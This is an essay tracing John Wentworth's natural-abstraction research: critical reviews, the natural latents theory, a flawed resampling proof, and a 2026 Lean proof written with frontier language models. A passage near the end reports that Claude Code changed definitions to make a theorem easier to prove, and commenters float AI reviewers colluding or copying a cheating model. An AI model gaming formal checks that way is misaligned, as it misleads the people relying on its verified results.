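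Infinite limits also caused problems. In the particle example, normally distributed errors can be arbitrarily large, so the redraws will eventually carry the pair to the other side. In the limit, they erase all information about which side the pair started on, and by the strict definition even the first description contains no redundant information. The Telephone theorem likewise applies only in the limit of an infinitely long line. With 10% errors, the fifth listener can still guess the digit fairly well, but in the limit a guess is no better than a coin toss. The reviewers point out that a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Most useful abstractions probably belong to such middle distances, which Wentworth agreed his theorems did not cover.

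No amount of careful proof-writing would have closed either gap, because nobody yet had the right statement to prove.

### What a persistent reader found

Nate Soares of MIRI published a harsher review twelve days later. He had studied Wentworth's work the year before and had questioned him during a shared plane trip that lasted about 36 hours. Soares thought the reviewers' account was better than his own overall. His main complaint was that Wentworth's technical results did not support the claims Wentworth made for them.

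Soares worked by asking for small examples. One of Wentworth's theorems implies that variables far along a sequence add almost no information about the rest of the system beyond what the redundant information already provides. Soares tried a sequence that repeated the same variable forever, and the theorem failed. Wentworth answered that the variables must all be different, which means the theorem needs infinitely many of them. Soares then constructed a case in which the answers for larger and larger finite systems did not approach the answer for the infinite one. He objected, "There are only finitely many windows!" He had hoped to learn something about ordinary concepts such as windows.

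Soares found a different kind of gap in how Wentworth used the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Wentworth thought it applied whenever the information connecting distant parts of a system is small. Soares pointed out that the theorem assumes a small summary of the data, which is a stronger condition. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a standard example of the difference. Its centre is a single number, but no summary of fixed size preserves everything that a growing set of samples reveals about it. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and admitted that he kept forgetting the distinction. A statistician might have noticed the problem immediately, so in this case one person could have supplied both the checking and the expertise.

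Soares also disputed Wentworth's view that financial markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because markets will pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose somebody offers Alice and Bob a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then offers the reverse. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob the second, so each misses a net gain of $2. Soares replied that sufficiently capable traders would accept both trades or agree on side payments. By Soares's account, Wentworth seemed to change his mind on the spot, but only after Soares had reduced an abstract objection to a case with two people.

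### Mathematics from neighbouring fields

Information theory ignores how hard information is to use. Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of a one-way permutation, a rule for scrambling a message that is easy to apply but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled message still contains all the information in the original. Two minds could therefore hold the same abstraction according to Wentworth's theory without either being able to translate the other's. The reviewers mention that a version of information theory with computational limits already exists, but they expect that adapting the agenda could take significant new work.

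Vanessa Kosoy made a related criticism in a comment on the review. She argued that if all minds learn the same abstractions, the theory has to address learning, particularly how much data and computation it takes to learn one abstraction rather than another. These are standard questions in learning theory, her own field. Of all the gaps, this one looks most like the result of missing expertise. Wentworth was aware of the problem, though, and told the reviewers that he completely agreed about representation and had spent most of the past month on it.

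Existing work did not always help. The reviewers discuss partial information decomposition, which tries to define the information that several variables share about a target. Researchers in that field had proved that no measure of redundancy can have all the properties they wanted. Wentworth told the reviewers that he did not find this work useful for his purposes, because it deals with small systems and he expected a satisfactory definition only for very large ones.

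### Whether precision should wait for the right definition

The reviewers thought Wentworth should have made his claims more precise after introducing them. A critic can refute an exact statement with a single counterexample, but has to refute every reading of an ambiguous one.

Wentworth replied in the comments that one should add formality only when it is the right formality. He had come to think the theory should handle approximations in finite systems, but he hadn't known the best way to do this, so he had written sketches at the level of detail he expected to survive a change of definitions. He thought academics often add an ill-fitting formalism just to complete a proof, because their work has to be easy to defend. He wanted to find the right pieces quickly and worry about defensible proofs later. He accepted part of the criticism and said it is hard to be both precise and readable.

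Jenner had not realized from the posts that Wentworth saw his results this way. He sympathized, and the appendix recommends working on finite systems and representation before completing more of the existing proofs. But he thought greater precision would help even someone who cared only about reaching the truth quickly, and that a careful researcher could be precise without drifting toward the wrong questions. He also expected turning the ideas into theorems about finite systems to be most of the work, whereas Wentworth's posts had given him the impression that much of the theory was done. Wentworth had called the core theory "80% nailed down" in one of them. He replied that Jenner's instincts might be better than his own, because the finite case had proved harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts.

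The exchange supports Wentworth on one point. By waiting, he avoided some wasted work, because a flawless proof about infinitely many variables would not have told him how to treat finitely many. But precision was also useful before anyone had the right definitions. Chan wrote out the Telephone theorem in what everyone agreed was the wrong setting, and the exact statement still made it easy to see that the theorem did not support the claim about low dimension.

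### Why nobody had closed the gaps earlier

In his post on redundant information, Wentworth wrote that he would mostly ignore certain subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". Jenner, Lang and Chan observed that no mathematician had done so. They did not object to some people producing ideas and others producing proofs, but they warned that this works only if someone does produce the proofs.

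The proofs could have gone unwritten because of a lack of collaborators, a preference for new ideas or a lack of credit for finishing someone else's work. The reviewers' success doesn't show which explanation is right, because they brought time, mathematical training and a fresh reading all at once. They also completed only the two proofs that already had detailed sketches, so their work is a poor guide to how quickly a collaborator could have dealt with the rest.

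Soares's history suggests that working with others would not have been enough to solve the harder problems. He had developed much the same hope for natural abstractions years earlier at MIRI, in discussion with others, and by his account his approach had not worked out. He thought Wentworth's theorem about redundant information could probably be repaired, but in the eleven months before his review he had not been confident enough in it to repair it himself.

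Jenner later wrote that he stood by the criticisms but was less sure that the review had been useful. He had wanted to give junior researchers a realistic picture of the agenda and make it easier for them to join, but interest in natural abstractions then declined. He guessed that it declined partly because Wentworth was writing less about the subject and no longer mentored at MATS, and partly because newer research directions had drawn people away. If he wrote such a review again, he would try harder to convey a few central disagreements and worry less about covering everything.

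## Natural latents from 2023 to 2025: a co-author joins and outsiders find a false proof

By late 2023 Wentworth, who had been working alone, had a partner, David Lorell. At the end of that year they published the theory of natural latents, which was meant to cover the approximate, finite cases that the 2023 review had found missing. Over the next two years they wrote a short paper whose theorems still stand. They also announced a proof of the result they wanted most, but two outsiders found that it was false.

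### What changed when Lorell joined

The partnership probably began in 2023 or earlier, since *Natural Latents*, the post that introduced the theory, describes it as something "we" had figured out over the past year. Wentworth estimated in *The Plan* (2024), one of his yearly research updates, that working with Lorell had been "about a 3x boost" for him. He also wrote that their results went far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person.

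That is one partner's impression of his own output, and he didn't say how he arrived at it. It also doesn't show whether Lorell mainly contributed time, skills or someone to argue with. Some of their joint work went badly. In late 2023 and early 2024 they spent three or four months on an image editor that was supposed to find natural latents inside an image-generating network and let people use them to change pictures. They took the easiest and hackiest option at each step, hoping to learn quickly whether the theory worked in practice. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned so little from it that both came to regard the project as a major mistake.

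The timing makes the effect of Lorell's arrival even harder to judge. Wentworth wrote in *The Plan* that poor handling of approximation had been the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics, and that natural latents basically solved it. But Jenner, Lang and Chan had pressed him on this point in March 2023, and he had already agreed with them when the new theory appeared nine months later. Lorell may have made the theory possible, or the critics may have, or Wentworth may have solved the problem by himself once he made it his priority.

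### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The definitions use three quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about X before seeing it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits because an observer can usually guess the result. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y, and it is zero exactly when Y determines X.

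Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The conditional version, I(X;Y|Λ), measures how much learning Y reduces that uncertainty for someone who already knows Λ.

The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)], is the average penalty for making predictions with the distribution Q when the true one is P. The order of P and Q matters. If a coin is fair and someone believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.737 bits a toss, but if the coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone believes it is fair, the penalty is 0.531 bits. The penalty has no upper limit, because Q can give almost no probability to something that happens often. The mutual information of X and Y is itself a KL divergence, where P is their true joint distribution and Q is the one they would have if they were independent.

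### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

In its simplest form the theory concerns two observed things, X and Y, and a latent variable Λ. For instance, X and Y could be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas, and Λ the temperature. Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if each of these is at most ε:

- I(X;Y|Λ), what the chunks still reveal about each other once the temperature is known;
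- I(Λ;X|Y), what the first chunk adds about the temperature for someone who has measured the second;
- I(Λ;Y|X), what the second chunk adds for someone who has measured the first.

Wentworth and Lorell call the condition on I(X;Y|Λ) "mediation" and the other two "redundancy". A deterministic natural latent has the same mediation condition but stricter redundancy conditions, which require H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) to each be at most ε, so that either chunk alone nearly determines Λ.

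Attaching the result of an unrelated die roll to the temperature shows the difference. The combined variable is as good a stochastic latent as the temperature alone, since neither chunk of gas carries any information about the die. But it is a bad deterministic latent, because measuring the gas leaves log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of uncertainty about the die. Less artificial latents have the same problem. If X and Y are two long batches of tosses of the same biased coin, they give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but neither determines the bias to ten decimal places.

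Replacing the bias with the exact share of heads in all the tosses removes the stray decimals but makes mediation fail. Anyone who knows the total and the first batch can subtract to get the number of heads in the second, so the batches are no longer independent. Wentworth and Lorell warned that the most subtle mistakes with natural latents tend to involve this kind of small uncertainty.

Let X be a fair bit and let Y copy it with a 10% chance of error. A constant Λ has no uncertainty, so its redundancy errors are zero, but it explains none of the dependence between X and Y, so its mediation error is all of I(X;Y), which is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If Λ is a copy of X instead, mediation is perfect and X determines Λ, but Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Λ, so the copy is slightly better. If Y has a 20% chance of error, the constant is better, with an error of 0.278 bits compared with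 0.722 for the copy. The constant and the copy have equal errors when Y is wrong about 11% of the time.

A stochastic latent can beat both. Suppose that when X and Y agree, Λ takes their shared value 96% of the time, and that when they disagree, a fair coin flip determines Λ. With 10% errors, the mediation error is 0.059 bits and the two redundancy errors are 0.105 bits each. The three errors total 0.269 bits, compared with 0.469 for the copy.

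### What Wentworth and Lorell could now prove

Each condition for a natural latent has a numerical error. Carrying these errors through every step of a proof gives a bound that holds for finite systems, unlike the Telephone theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, a paper dated 5 September 2025, build everything on one such bound. Suppose Λ mediates between X and Y with error ε₁, and R is some other variable that X alone and Y alone each determine to within ε₂. Then Λ determines R to within ε₁ + 2ε₂:

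H(R|Λ) ≤ I(X;Y|Λ) + H(R|X) + H(R|Y).

The authors prove this with diagrams, but it also follows from a few lines of information theory. Given Λ, the uncertainty about R is the information X provides about R plus the uncertainty that remains once X is also known. The remaining uncertainty is at most H(R|X). Given Λ, the information X provides about R is at most the information it provides about Y and R together. That is at most I(X;Y|Λ), the information about Y, plus H(R|Y), because once Y is known, the additional information about R can't exceed the uncertainty left in R.

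In the paper's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand tosses show the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of 6%. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is zero, and the theorem implies that the bias determines the first batch's majority to within 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly.

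The paper's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X and Y but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must mediate between X and Y. Alice is guaranteed that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a deterministic natural latent. If it is, the guarantee follows from the bound above, with Bob's latent as Λ and Alice's as R. Conversely, Bob could use X itself or Y itself as his latent, since either one trivially mediates between the two. Alice's guarantee must cover those choices, so X alone and Y alone must each determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

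No comparable statement of when two minds must share a concept existed before 2023, but its conditions are restrictive. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into X and Y. The paper assumes this agreement, which was the difficulty with the two particles in the 2023 review. "Determines" also places no limit on how hard the function is to compute. A good natural latent may not exist, either. For example, two single tosses of a coin contain too little information to establish its bias.

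By the end of that year Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, thought one could reasonably call natural latents the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the core problem. A reader replied that they didn't look like much progress. He thought the authors had gone from a few examples straight to a general theory that lumped together things as different as a particular rigid body and the category "tree". More precise theorems don't answer that objection, because it is about whether the definitions fit human concepts.

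### A conjecture with a $500 bounty

An earlier version of the paper, written about a year before for the ILIAD proceedings, used stochastic latents. *Natural Latents*, the post that accompanied the new version, called the old one "mediocre" because stochastic latents had added an ugly caveat to every result. The co-authors had known that deterministic latents were cleaner, but were afraid that using them would exclude too many real systems.

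That worry would disappear if every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. This is easy to show when the errors are zero. The possible values of X and Y then fall into separate blocks. Either variable alone determines the block, and X and Y are independent within each block, so the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. With small errors, the blocks are no longer cleanly separated and the argument fails.

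On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the error need only grow by a small factor, such as two or three. Several readers tried to build the deterministic latent by discarding detail. With the biased coin, for example, one can keep only the first few binary digits of the bias. Dropping each digit reduces the uncertainty about the latent but makes the two batches less independent given the remaining digits. A proof would have to show that there is always a good place to stop, and nobody found such a proof.

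The problem held up the authors' other work, and they spent most of the next four months on it. In August they closed the bounty with a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it.

Their proof starts by replacing the latent Λ with Λ′, a new sample drawn from the distribution of Λ given Y alone. Given Y, X provides no further information about Λ′, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. Resampling could increase the other errors, but their separate post *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* had argued that the other redundancy error ends up at most nine times as large as the worse of the original two. The rest of the proof considers latents that are Pareto optimal, meaning that none of their errors can be reduced without increasing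 another. If such a latent also has one redundancy error of exactly zero, its values can be grouped into blocks much as in the exact case, which they called a "big and very welcome surprise".

They had noticed this while assuming that they could resample freely, which they wrongly believed they had already proved. The post with the constant nine was supposed to supply the missing argument.

Readers congratulated them. One had been unexcited by their recent results, which had seemed to strengthen the foundations without advancing the core ideas, and took this proof as evidence that deeper progress was possible. Another had written a summary of the theorem for a friend after reading only the recap. A third had tried and failed to find a way around the Pareto step, which is a different part of the argument from resampling. Two weeks later the authors published their paper on deterministic latents,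 believing that considering only deterministic latents lost no generality. Its theorems still hold because none of them depends on the false proof, but the paper may cover fewer systems than its authors thought.

### The step that failed

KL divergences are awkward to combine because, unlike with ordinary distances, the divergence from P to R can be larger than the sum of the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R. Wentworth and Lorell therefore switched to the Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between two distributions after each probability is replaced by its square root. If P and Q are close enough, the KL divergence (with natural logarithms) is about twice the square of this distance. They found a path of three steps between the distributions they wanted to compare, each step at most d long. The whole path was then at most 3d long, and since error scales with the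 square of the distance, the error was at most 3² = 9 times the original.

All this works only when the distributions are close, so they needed to reduce the general case to that one. They tried to do this by revealing Λ only with some small probability p and showing a blank the rest of the time, which multiplies every error by p. If the bound failed for some large errors, it would therefore also fail for arbitrarily small ones, so proving the bound for tiny errors seemed to be enough.

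But the approximation is only accurate when the ratio Q/P is close to 1 for every outcome, and small errors don't guarantee that. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.1 under P and 0.4 under Q. If p is one in a thousand, these become 0.0001 and 0.0004. The difference is now only 0.0003, but Q is still four times P. If the remaining probability is all on the blank, the true divergence is about 0.16p and the approximation gives 0.20p, so it is 24% too high however small p is. When P is much larger than Q, the approximation is too low, and there is no limit to how large the shortfall can be.

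When the authors heard about the problem, they at first thought it might not be fatal, because the terms they had neglected do go to zero as p shrinks. But the terms they had kept go to zero just as fast.

A small example violates the bound. Let X and Y both be 0 almost always. With a probability of one in a trillion, Y is 1 and X is 0, and with the same probability both are 1. Let Λ be a copy of X. The only error comes from the cases where Y is 1, which leave one bit of uncertainty about Λ, or 2 × 10⁻¹² bits on average.

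Now resample Λ from Y. Whenever Y is 1, a coin toss decides Λ′, so Λ′ can be 1 while X is 0, which was impossible for Λ. Someone who knows that X is 0 and then sees Λ′ = 1 learns that a one-in-a-trillion event has occurred, which is worth about 40 bits. This happens with probability 5 × 10⁻¹³, so the new error is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ bits, slightly more than ten times the old one. If the rare events are rarer still, they carry more information when they happen, and the ratio grows without limit. (The authors had assumed that no combination has probability zero, but giving the missing ones far smaller probabilities barely changes the result.)

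### Why people took the counterexamples for rounding errors

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw during a Dovetail project. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they write that they wanted practice with proofs about natural latents and had planned to try for the bounty, but the authors published their proof just before Gillen and Harwood started (Gillen and Harwood, 2026). They decided to work through it and try to improve the constant. After about 20 hours they had found a fatal flaw, and they spent several more days confirming it.

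They found the flaw in the proof through a numerical test. One of them recalled in the comments under the resampling post that they had by then gone through the argument and "felt confident of every step". They only wanted numerical evidence for a smaller constant before trying to prove one. Their program instead found a case where the ratio was above ten. He was certain this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in his code.

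He had good reason to think so, because standard computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, and in these cases nearly all the probability was on one outcome. The divergences that mattered were so small that rounding errors could easily be larger. The pair repeated the calculation with SymPy, a Python library that can carry as many digits as the user requests, and still found the violation. They later discovered that SymPy had a bug that occasionally lost precision, and moved to Mathematica.

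Wentworth and Lorell had seen the same warning sign. A plot in their post implied a worst ratio of about eight, just inside the proven limit, and they attributed some irregularities in the plot to the search program failing to find the maximum. After Gillen and Harwood reported the flaw, one of the post's two authors wrote that their own searches had also produced apparent counterexamples, with nearly all the weight on one outcome, and that they had thought it was "just numerical error".

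So a co-author did not supply the missing check. Both authors had the evidence, but they believed the theorem and explained the evidence away. The outsiders made the same mistake for a day. They seem to have kept going because they needed an accurate number for their next step, whereas the authors had a finished proof and a good deal of further work that depended on it.

One other reader had come close to finding the error. They commented on the resampling post that the scaling trick "feels like magic" and made them suspicious, while everything else made sense. The proof did go wrong at that trick. The authors replied by describing how they had come up with it. The exchange fits well with Thurston's view that mathematicians are better at sensing weak points than at checking formal correctness, but a suspicion is of little use until someone takes the time to investigate it.

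### The authors' reaction and a partial repair

The authors heard the news in mid-October 2025, about eight weeks after announcing the proof. They started working on the problem the same day and posted their progress in the comments. Lorell helped strengthen the counterexamples until they showed that the error could grow by any factor, so replacing nine with a larger constant would not fix the claim. The authors were soon more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

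Over the following days they proposed a new conjecture about imposing the redundancy conditions one after another. Lorell refuted its most general version numerically. After an evening of working with a language model, they proved a narrower version, which says that the error from imposing both conditions in turn is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each separately. Here a co-author did catch a mistake, but the conjecture was new, neither of them had built on it yet, and both expected trouble.

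The new theorem didn't fix the old one, because it weights errors by their probability in the original distribution. The old claim requires weighting them by their probability after resampling, which may make previously rare or impossible combinations much more common. In the trillion-to-one example, all of the error comes from the case Λ′ = 1 with X = 0, which has probability zero in the original distribution.

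At the end of October, Lorell (2025) showed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that resampling does work if one measures errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of P and Q is the mean of their KL divergences from the average of the two distributions. That average gives every outcome at least half the probability it has under P or Q, so the divergence can't exceed one bit, and a rare surprise can no longer contribute 40 bits. The square root of the divergence is also a distance, so Lorell could add distances along a path without assuming that anything was small. He proved that resampling makes one redundancy error zero and leaves each of the other two errors at no more than five times the sum of the original three.

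This time he tested the bound numerically, on random cases and with a program designed to break it. A reader also had an AI model write a search for counterexamples. The search found none, though the reader admitted to not having read the code.

Whether the repair is good depends on what the error is supposed to measure. KL divergence measures how much worse a mind predicts the world when it uses the wrong model. One commenter argued that it should therefore be asymmetric, because one of the two distributions is the true one, and that anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Lorell thought the Jensen–Shannon divergence looked somewhat ad hoc and wanted a firmer justification before moving the whole theory over to it. The original conjecture, stated with KL divergence, was open again.

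### Finding the flaw did not produce a proof

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the conjecture part-time for the rest of the year without finding a counterexample. For two-valued X and Y, they searched for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic one and added up the three errors of each. The deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic total. When X and Y had three values each, the largest ratios they trusted were around 1.79. In the simple noisy-bit example above, where Y is wrong 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.469/0.269, or about 1.74, which is close to the largest they found.

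They had more trouble with the proof. Two deterministic latents are always available, a constant and a copy of one of the variables, so the best deterministic error is never more than the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum. They assumed that a stochastic latent with a smaller error existed and tried to derive a contradiction from the three conditions, but failed. They thought the approach might still work for someone "more comfortable than us at manipulating information-theoretic inequalities".

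A reader pointed out in the comments that it can't work for every distribution. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, yet I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) all equal k bits. Zero is less than any fixed fraction of k, so the lower bound they wanted is false in general. One of the pair who had caught the authors' mistake thanked the reader for correcting theirs.

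Another attempt treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. The standard inequality for KL divergences of mixtures then gives an upper bound on the stochastic error, but they needed a lower bound. Inequalities in the other direction exist, but their factor grew without bound as one of the quantities approached zero.

The pair got furthest in the special case where X and Y are both fair bits. They found a formula for what seems to be the best stochastic latent, using a root of a sixth-degree polynomial, and the worst ratio was again about 1.82. Even in this case the proof was not quite complete, because they had shown that small changes to the latent make it worse but had not ruled out a better latent that differs by more.

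Gillen and Harwood worked together, with plenty of time and a precise statement to work on, and they checked proofs well enough to overturn a published argument. They said they got no further because they lacked skill with a particular kind of inequality, which suggests that expertise was the limit. But the people who posed the problem had also failed to solve it in four months, as had the readers who tried for the bounty, so it may just have been hard. In January 2026 the pair guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve it in the next year or two, and a new proof appeared that August.

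## A machine-checked proof in 2026: AI systems in place of a mathematical collaborator

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture that he and Wentworth had wrongly believed they had proved a year earlier. They were never able to repair the old argument, as they acknowledge in a note added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Instead, Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to get frontier language models to write a proof in Lean. The case is useful because it comes close to adding mathematical skill and checking to an agenda without adding another person.

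### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. An author can write out every step or use commands that search for the routine ones. Lean turns the result into a fully explicit argument, in which each step applies a logical rule, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks the argument and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. In the coin proof, for example, the step that adds up the variances would use a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which applies only to independent variables, so an author who had forgotten to assume independence could not complete that step.

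According to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, Lean's kernel has only a couple of thousand lines of code, while Mathlib has more than 283,000 theorems. The kernel rechecks everything at the end, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. This suits language models, which can produce plausible steps quickly but often get them wrong. The model suggests a step, Lean returns an error message or what remains to be proved, and the model tries again, even after more wrong versions than most human colleagues would read.

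Authors can still leave gaps in a Lean proof. They can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or declare axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a machine learning paper, comes with a Lean verification of its five theoretical results that contains no "sorry". But the verification declares several textbook facts as axioms, either because Mathlib lacked them or because connecting them to the paper's statements would have taken too much programming. This shortcut is reasonable if the axioms state the facts correctly, which Lean can't check. A simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. When a reader had Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, audit a later version of Lorell's files, the list contained only the three standard axioms on which most of Mathlib rests.

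### What Lean cannot check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the author meant. Because of a faulty definition, Isabelle once accepted a theorem about primes that applied to no numbers. An impossible assumption, such as a prime equal to 4, would have the same effect in Lean.

Less obvious mistakes can come from Lean's conventions. Lean sets log 0 and division by zero equal to 0, so that every formula has a value. Suppose an author copies the formula for KL divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), directly into Lean. If Q gives zero probability to something that actually happens, the true divergence is infinite, but these conventions make that term zero. A model of the world would then get no penalty for ruling out what happened, and Lean would accept any theorems that followed from the definition.

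The order of words such as "every" and "some" also matters. Lorell wanted a single constant that works for every distribution of X and Y. Proving that every distribution has some constant that works for it is much easier, because one can look at the distribution before choosing a large enough number. In this version, only distributions with a perfect stochastic latent need an argument, and Wentworth and Lorell already had one. The easier version is nearly worthless, but it looks almost the same in Lean as the one Lorell wanted.

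Experienced people make such mistakes often. Min, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that researchers found 118 errors among the 371 human-written formal statements in the ProofNet benchmark, or 31.8%. Another benchmark, PutnamBench, had at least 58 errors in 672 statements. Min and colleagues know of no automatic method that handles most cases and reliably tells whether a formal statement matches its informal meaning, so a person has to read the statement.

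Errors inside a long proof are less worrying than errors in the statement of the final theorem. If a model misstates an intermediate lemma, the next step usually can't use it, and the proof gets stuck. No later step depends on the final theorem, so a mistake there can easily go unnoticed.

### What Lorell's theorem states

Let X and Y each take finitely many values. For any latent variable Λ, add up the three stochastic errors:

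S(Λ) = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X).

For a latent Γ that is a function of X and Y, add up the three deterministic errors:

D(Γ) = I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y).

The theorem is that there is a constant C such that, for every joint distribution of X and Y, some Γ satisfies

D(Γ) ≤ C · S(Λ) for every Λ.

If a stochastic natural latent exists, then a deterministic one exists whose total error is at most C times as large, where C doesn't depend on how many values X and Y can take. Lorell noted that this result is stronger than the one he and Wentworth had been aiming for, because a single Γ satisfies the bound for every possible Λ.

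His first proof gave C = 1771. He wrote that he wouldn't try to explain where the number came from, partly because he expected to replace it soon. It is much larger than the 9 in the false proof, and it makes the theorem very weak in practice. If X and Y share one bit of information, a useless latent that never changes has a total error of one bit. The theorem therefore guarantees something better only if the stochastic error is below 1/1771, or about 0.0006 bits. In the noisy-bit example, where Y copies X with a 10% chance of error, a stochastic latent had a total error of 0.269 bits. The theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 476 bits, while copying X gives an error of 0.469 bits.

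### From 1771 to less than 7

Other people soon lowered the constant. One used Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, to get it down to 698, and further Lean proofs brought it to 517 and then 96. A later contributor combined work by Lorell and two others into a single, completely rewritten Lean proof that C can be less than 7. If X and Y share one bit, the theorem now gives a nontrivial bound whenever the stochastic error is below about 0.14 bits.

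The constant can't fall below a given number if there is even one distribution for which every deterministic latent is at least that many times worse than some stochastic one. Lorell's own tests kept giving ratios of about 1.838, close to the 1.82 that Gillen and Harwood had found for two-valued variables. Others then found examples that raised the lower bound to 1.94, 1.95 and 1.96, and people began to wonder whether the smallest possible constant was exactly 2. A Lean proof shows that a factor of 2 is enough when X and Y are two-valued. It isn't enough in general, because someone has since found an example, built on thirty points around a circle, that needs a constant slightly above 2.

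The small cases that everyone had tested therefore suggested a figure that was too low. The proof of the new lower bound uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range certain to contain the true value. The proof is not in Lean, but these methods remove the doubt about rounding errors that led people to dismiss real counterexamples in 2025.

Another contributor used GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to extend the theorem to any number of observed variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. He reviewed the formal definitions and statements and was satisfied with them. While answering a reader's question about how he measured the errors, he noticed that he had proved the wrong theorem, although Lean had checked every step correctly. He had meant to cover latents that one can recover from any single variable, such as a temperature that one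 can read off any one of several chunks of gas. His Lean statement instead covered latents that one can recover from the remaining variables after dropping any one. These conditions are the same when there are two variables, so he could not have noticed the difference from the original theorem. He later added proofs for both versions and everything in between.

### Whether it was the right theorem

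One commenter immediately worried that the models might have proved something slightly different from the conjecture in Lorell's own proof. Another could answer because he had written his own formal version of the conjecture before the announcement, without AI. He connected Lorell's files to it with a little extra code, which gave him a proof of his own statement. He also ran the result through Comparator, so he no longer needed to trust anything an AI had written. Comparator checks whether a proof file proves the statements in a separate target file, and it is harder to trick than ordinary Lean checking.

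This is strong evidence, since two statements written by different people are unlikely to contain the same mistake. A third person read the main Lean statement and its definitions and thought they were correct. Someone else had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus look for exploits and for differences from the intended theorem, and they found none. He joked that the models might all be conspiring, and a reply pointed out that they wouldn't need to, because a model that reads text written by a cheating model might start working the same way. Two AI reviewers could then miss the same errors, much as co-authors can.

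AI review did catch smaller problems. In the audit of the version with C = 698, Claude Opus 5 confirmed the proof but pointed out that the main theorems in the files, which other people would use, still had the old value of 1771.

There are good reasons not to let AI models write the theorem statement. *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* is a funding proposal by a mathematician who completed MATS and wants to formalize work by Wentworth, Kosoy and others. He has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. He would write the definitions and statements himself, along with small lemmas to test that they behave as expected, and leave most of the proofs to AI. This works best when the statement is much shorter than the proof, as it was for Lorell. The proposal asks for at least $7,000, and no one had bid on it.

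Even a faithful formal statement may cover only part of the written one. For *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026), the authors used generative AI to translate their main theorem into Lean. The Lean version assumes the conclusion of the part of the argument that uses mutual information, and starts from there. The authors disclose this, but anyone who hears only that they verified the theorem in Lean will overestimate what they checked.

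### People who tried the same thing and failed

Others were working on the problem besides Lorell. One researcher prompted Claude Fable in the background for around two weeks while doing other work, until it produced a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant. He didn't trust the proof and pushed the model to formalize it in Lean. For a week, the model's estimate of the remaining work stayed at a couple more sessions. It had found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times, and he gave up because he couldn't tell how much of it was real. Another person had been using spare AI quota on the problem each week, also without success.

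These attempts make it harder to say what produced the proof. The failed attempts seem to have received much less human attention than Lorell's, and he was also experimenting with how to organize the models' work. He had also spent four months on the conjecture with Wentworth in 2025. But several people were trying with similar models at about the same time, so one may have succeeded by luck. The model that failed to finish a proof for one researcher later helped someone else bring the constant down to 698.

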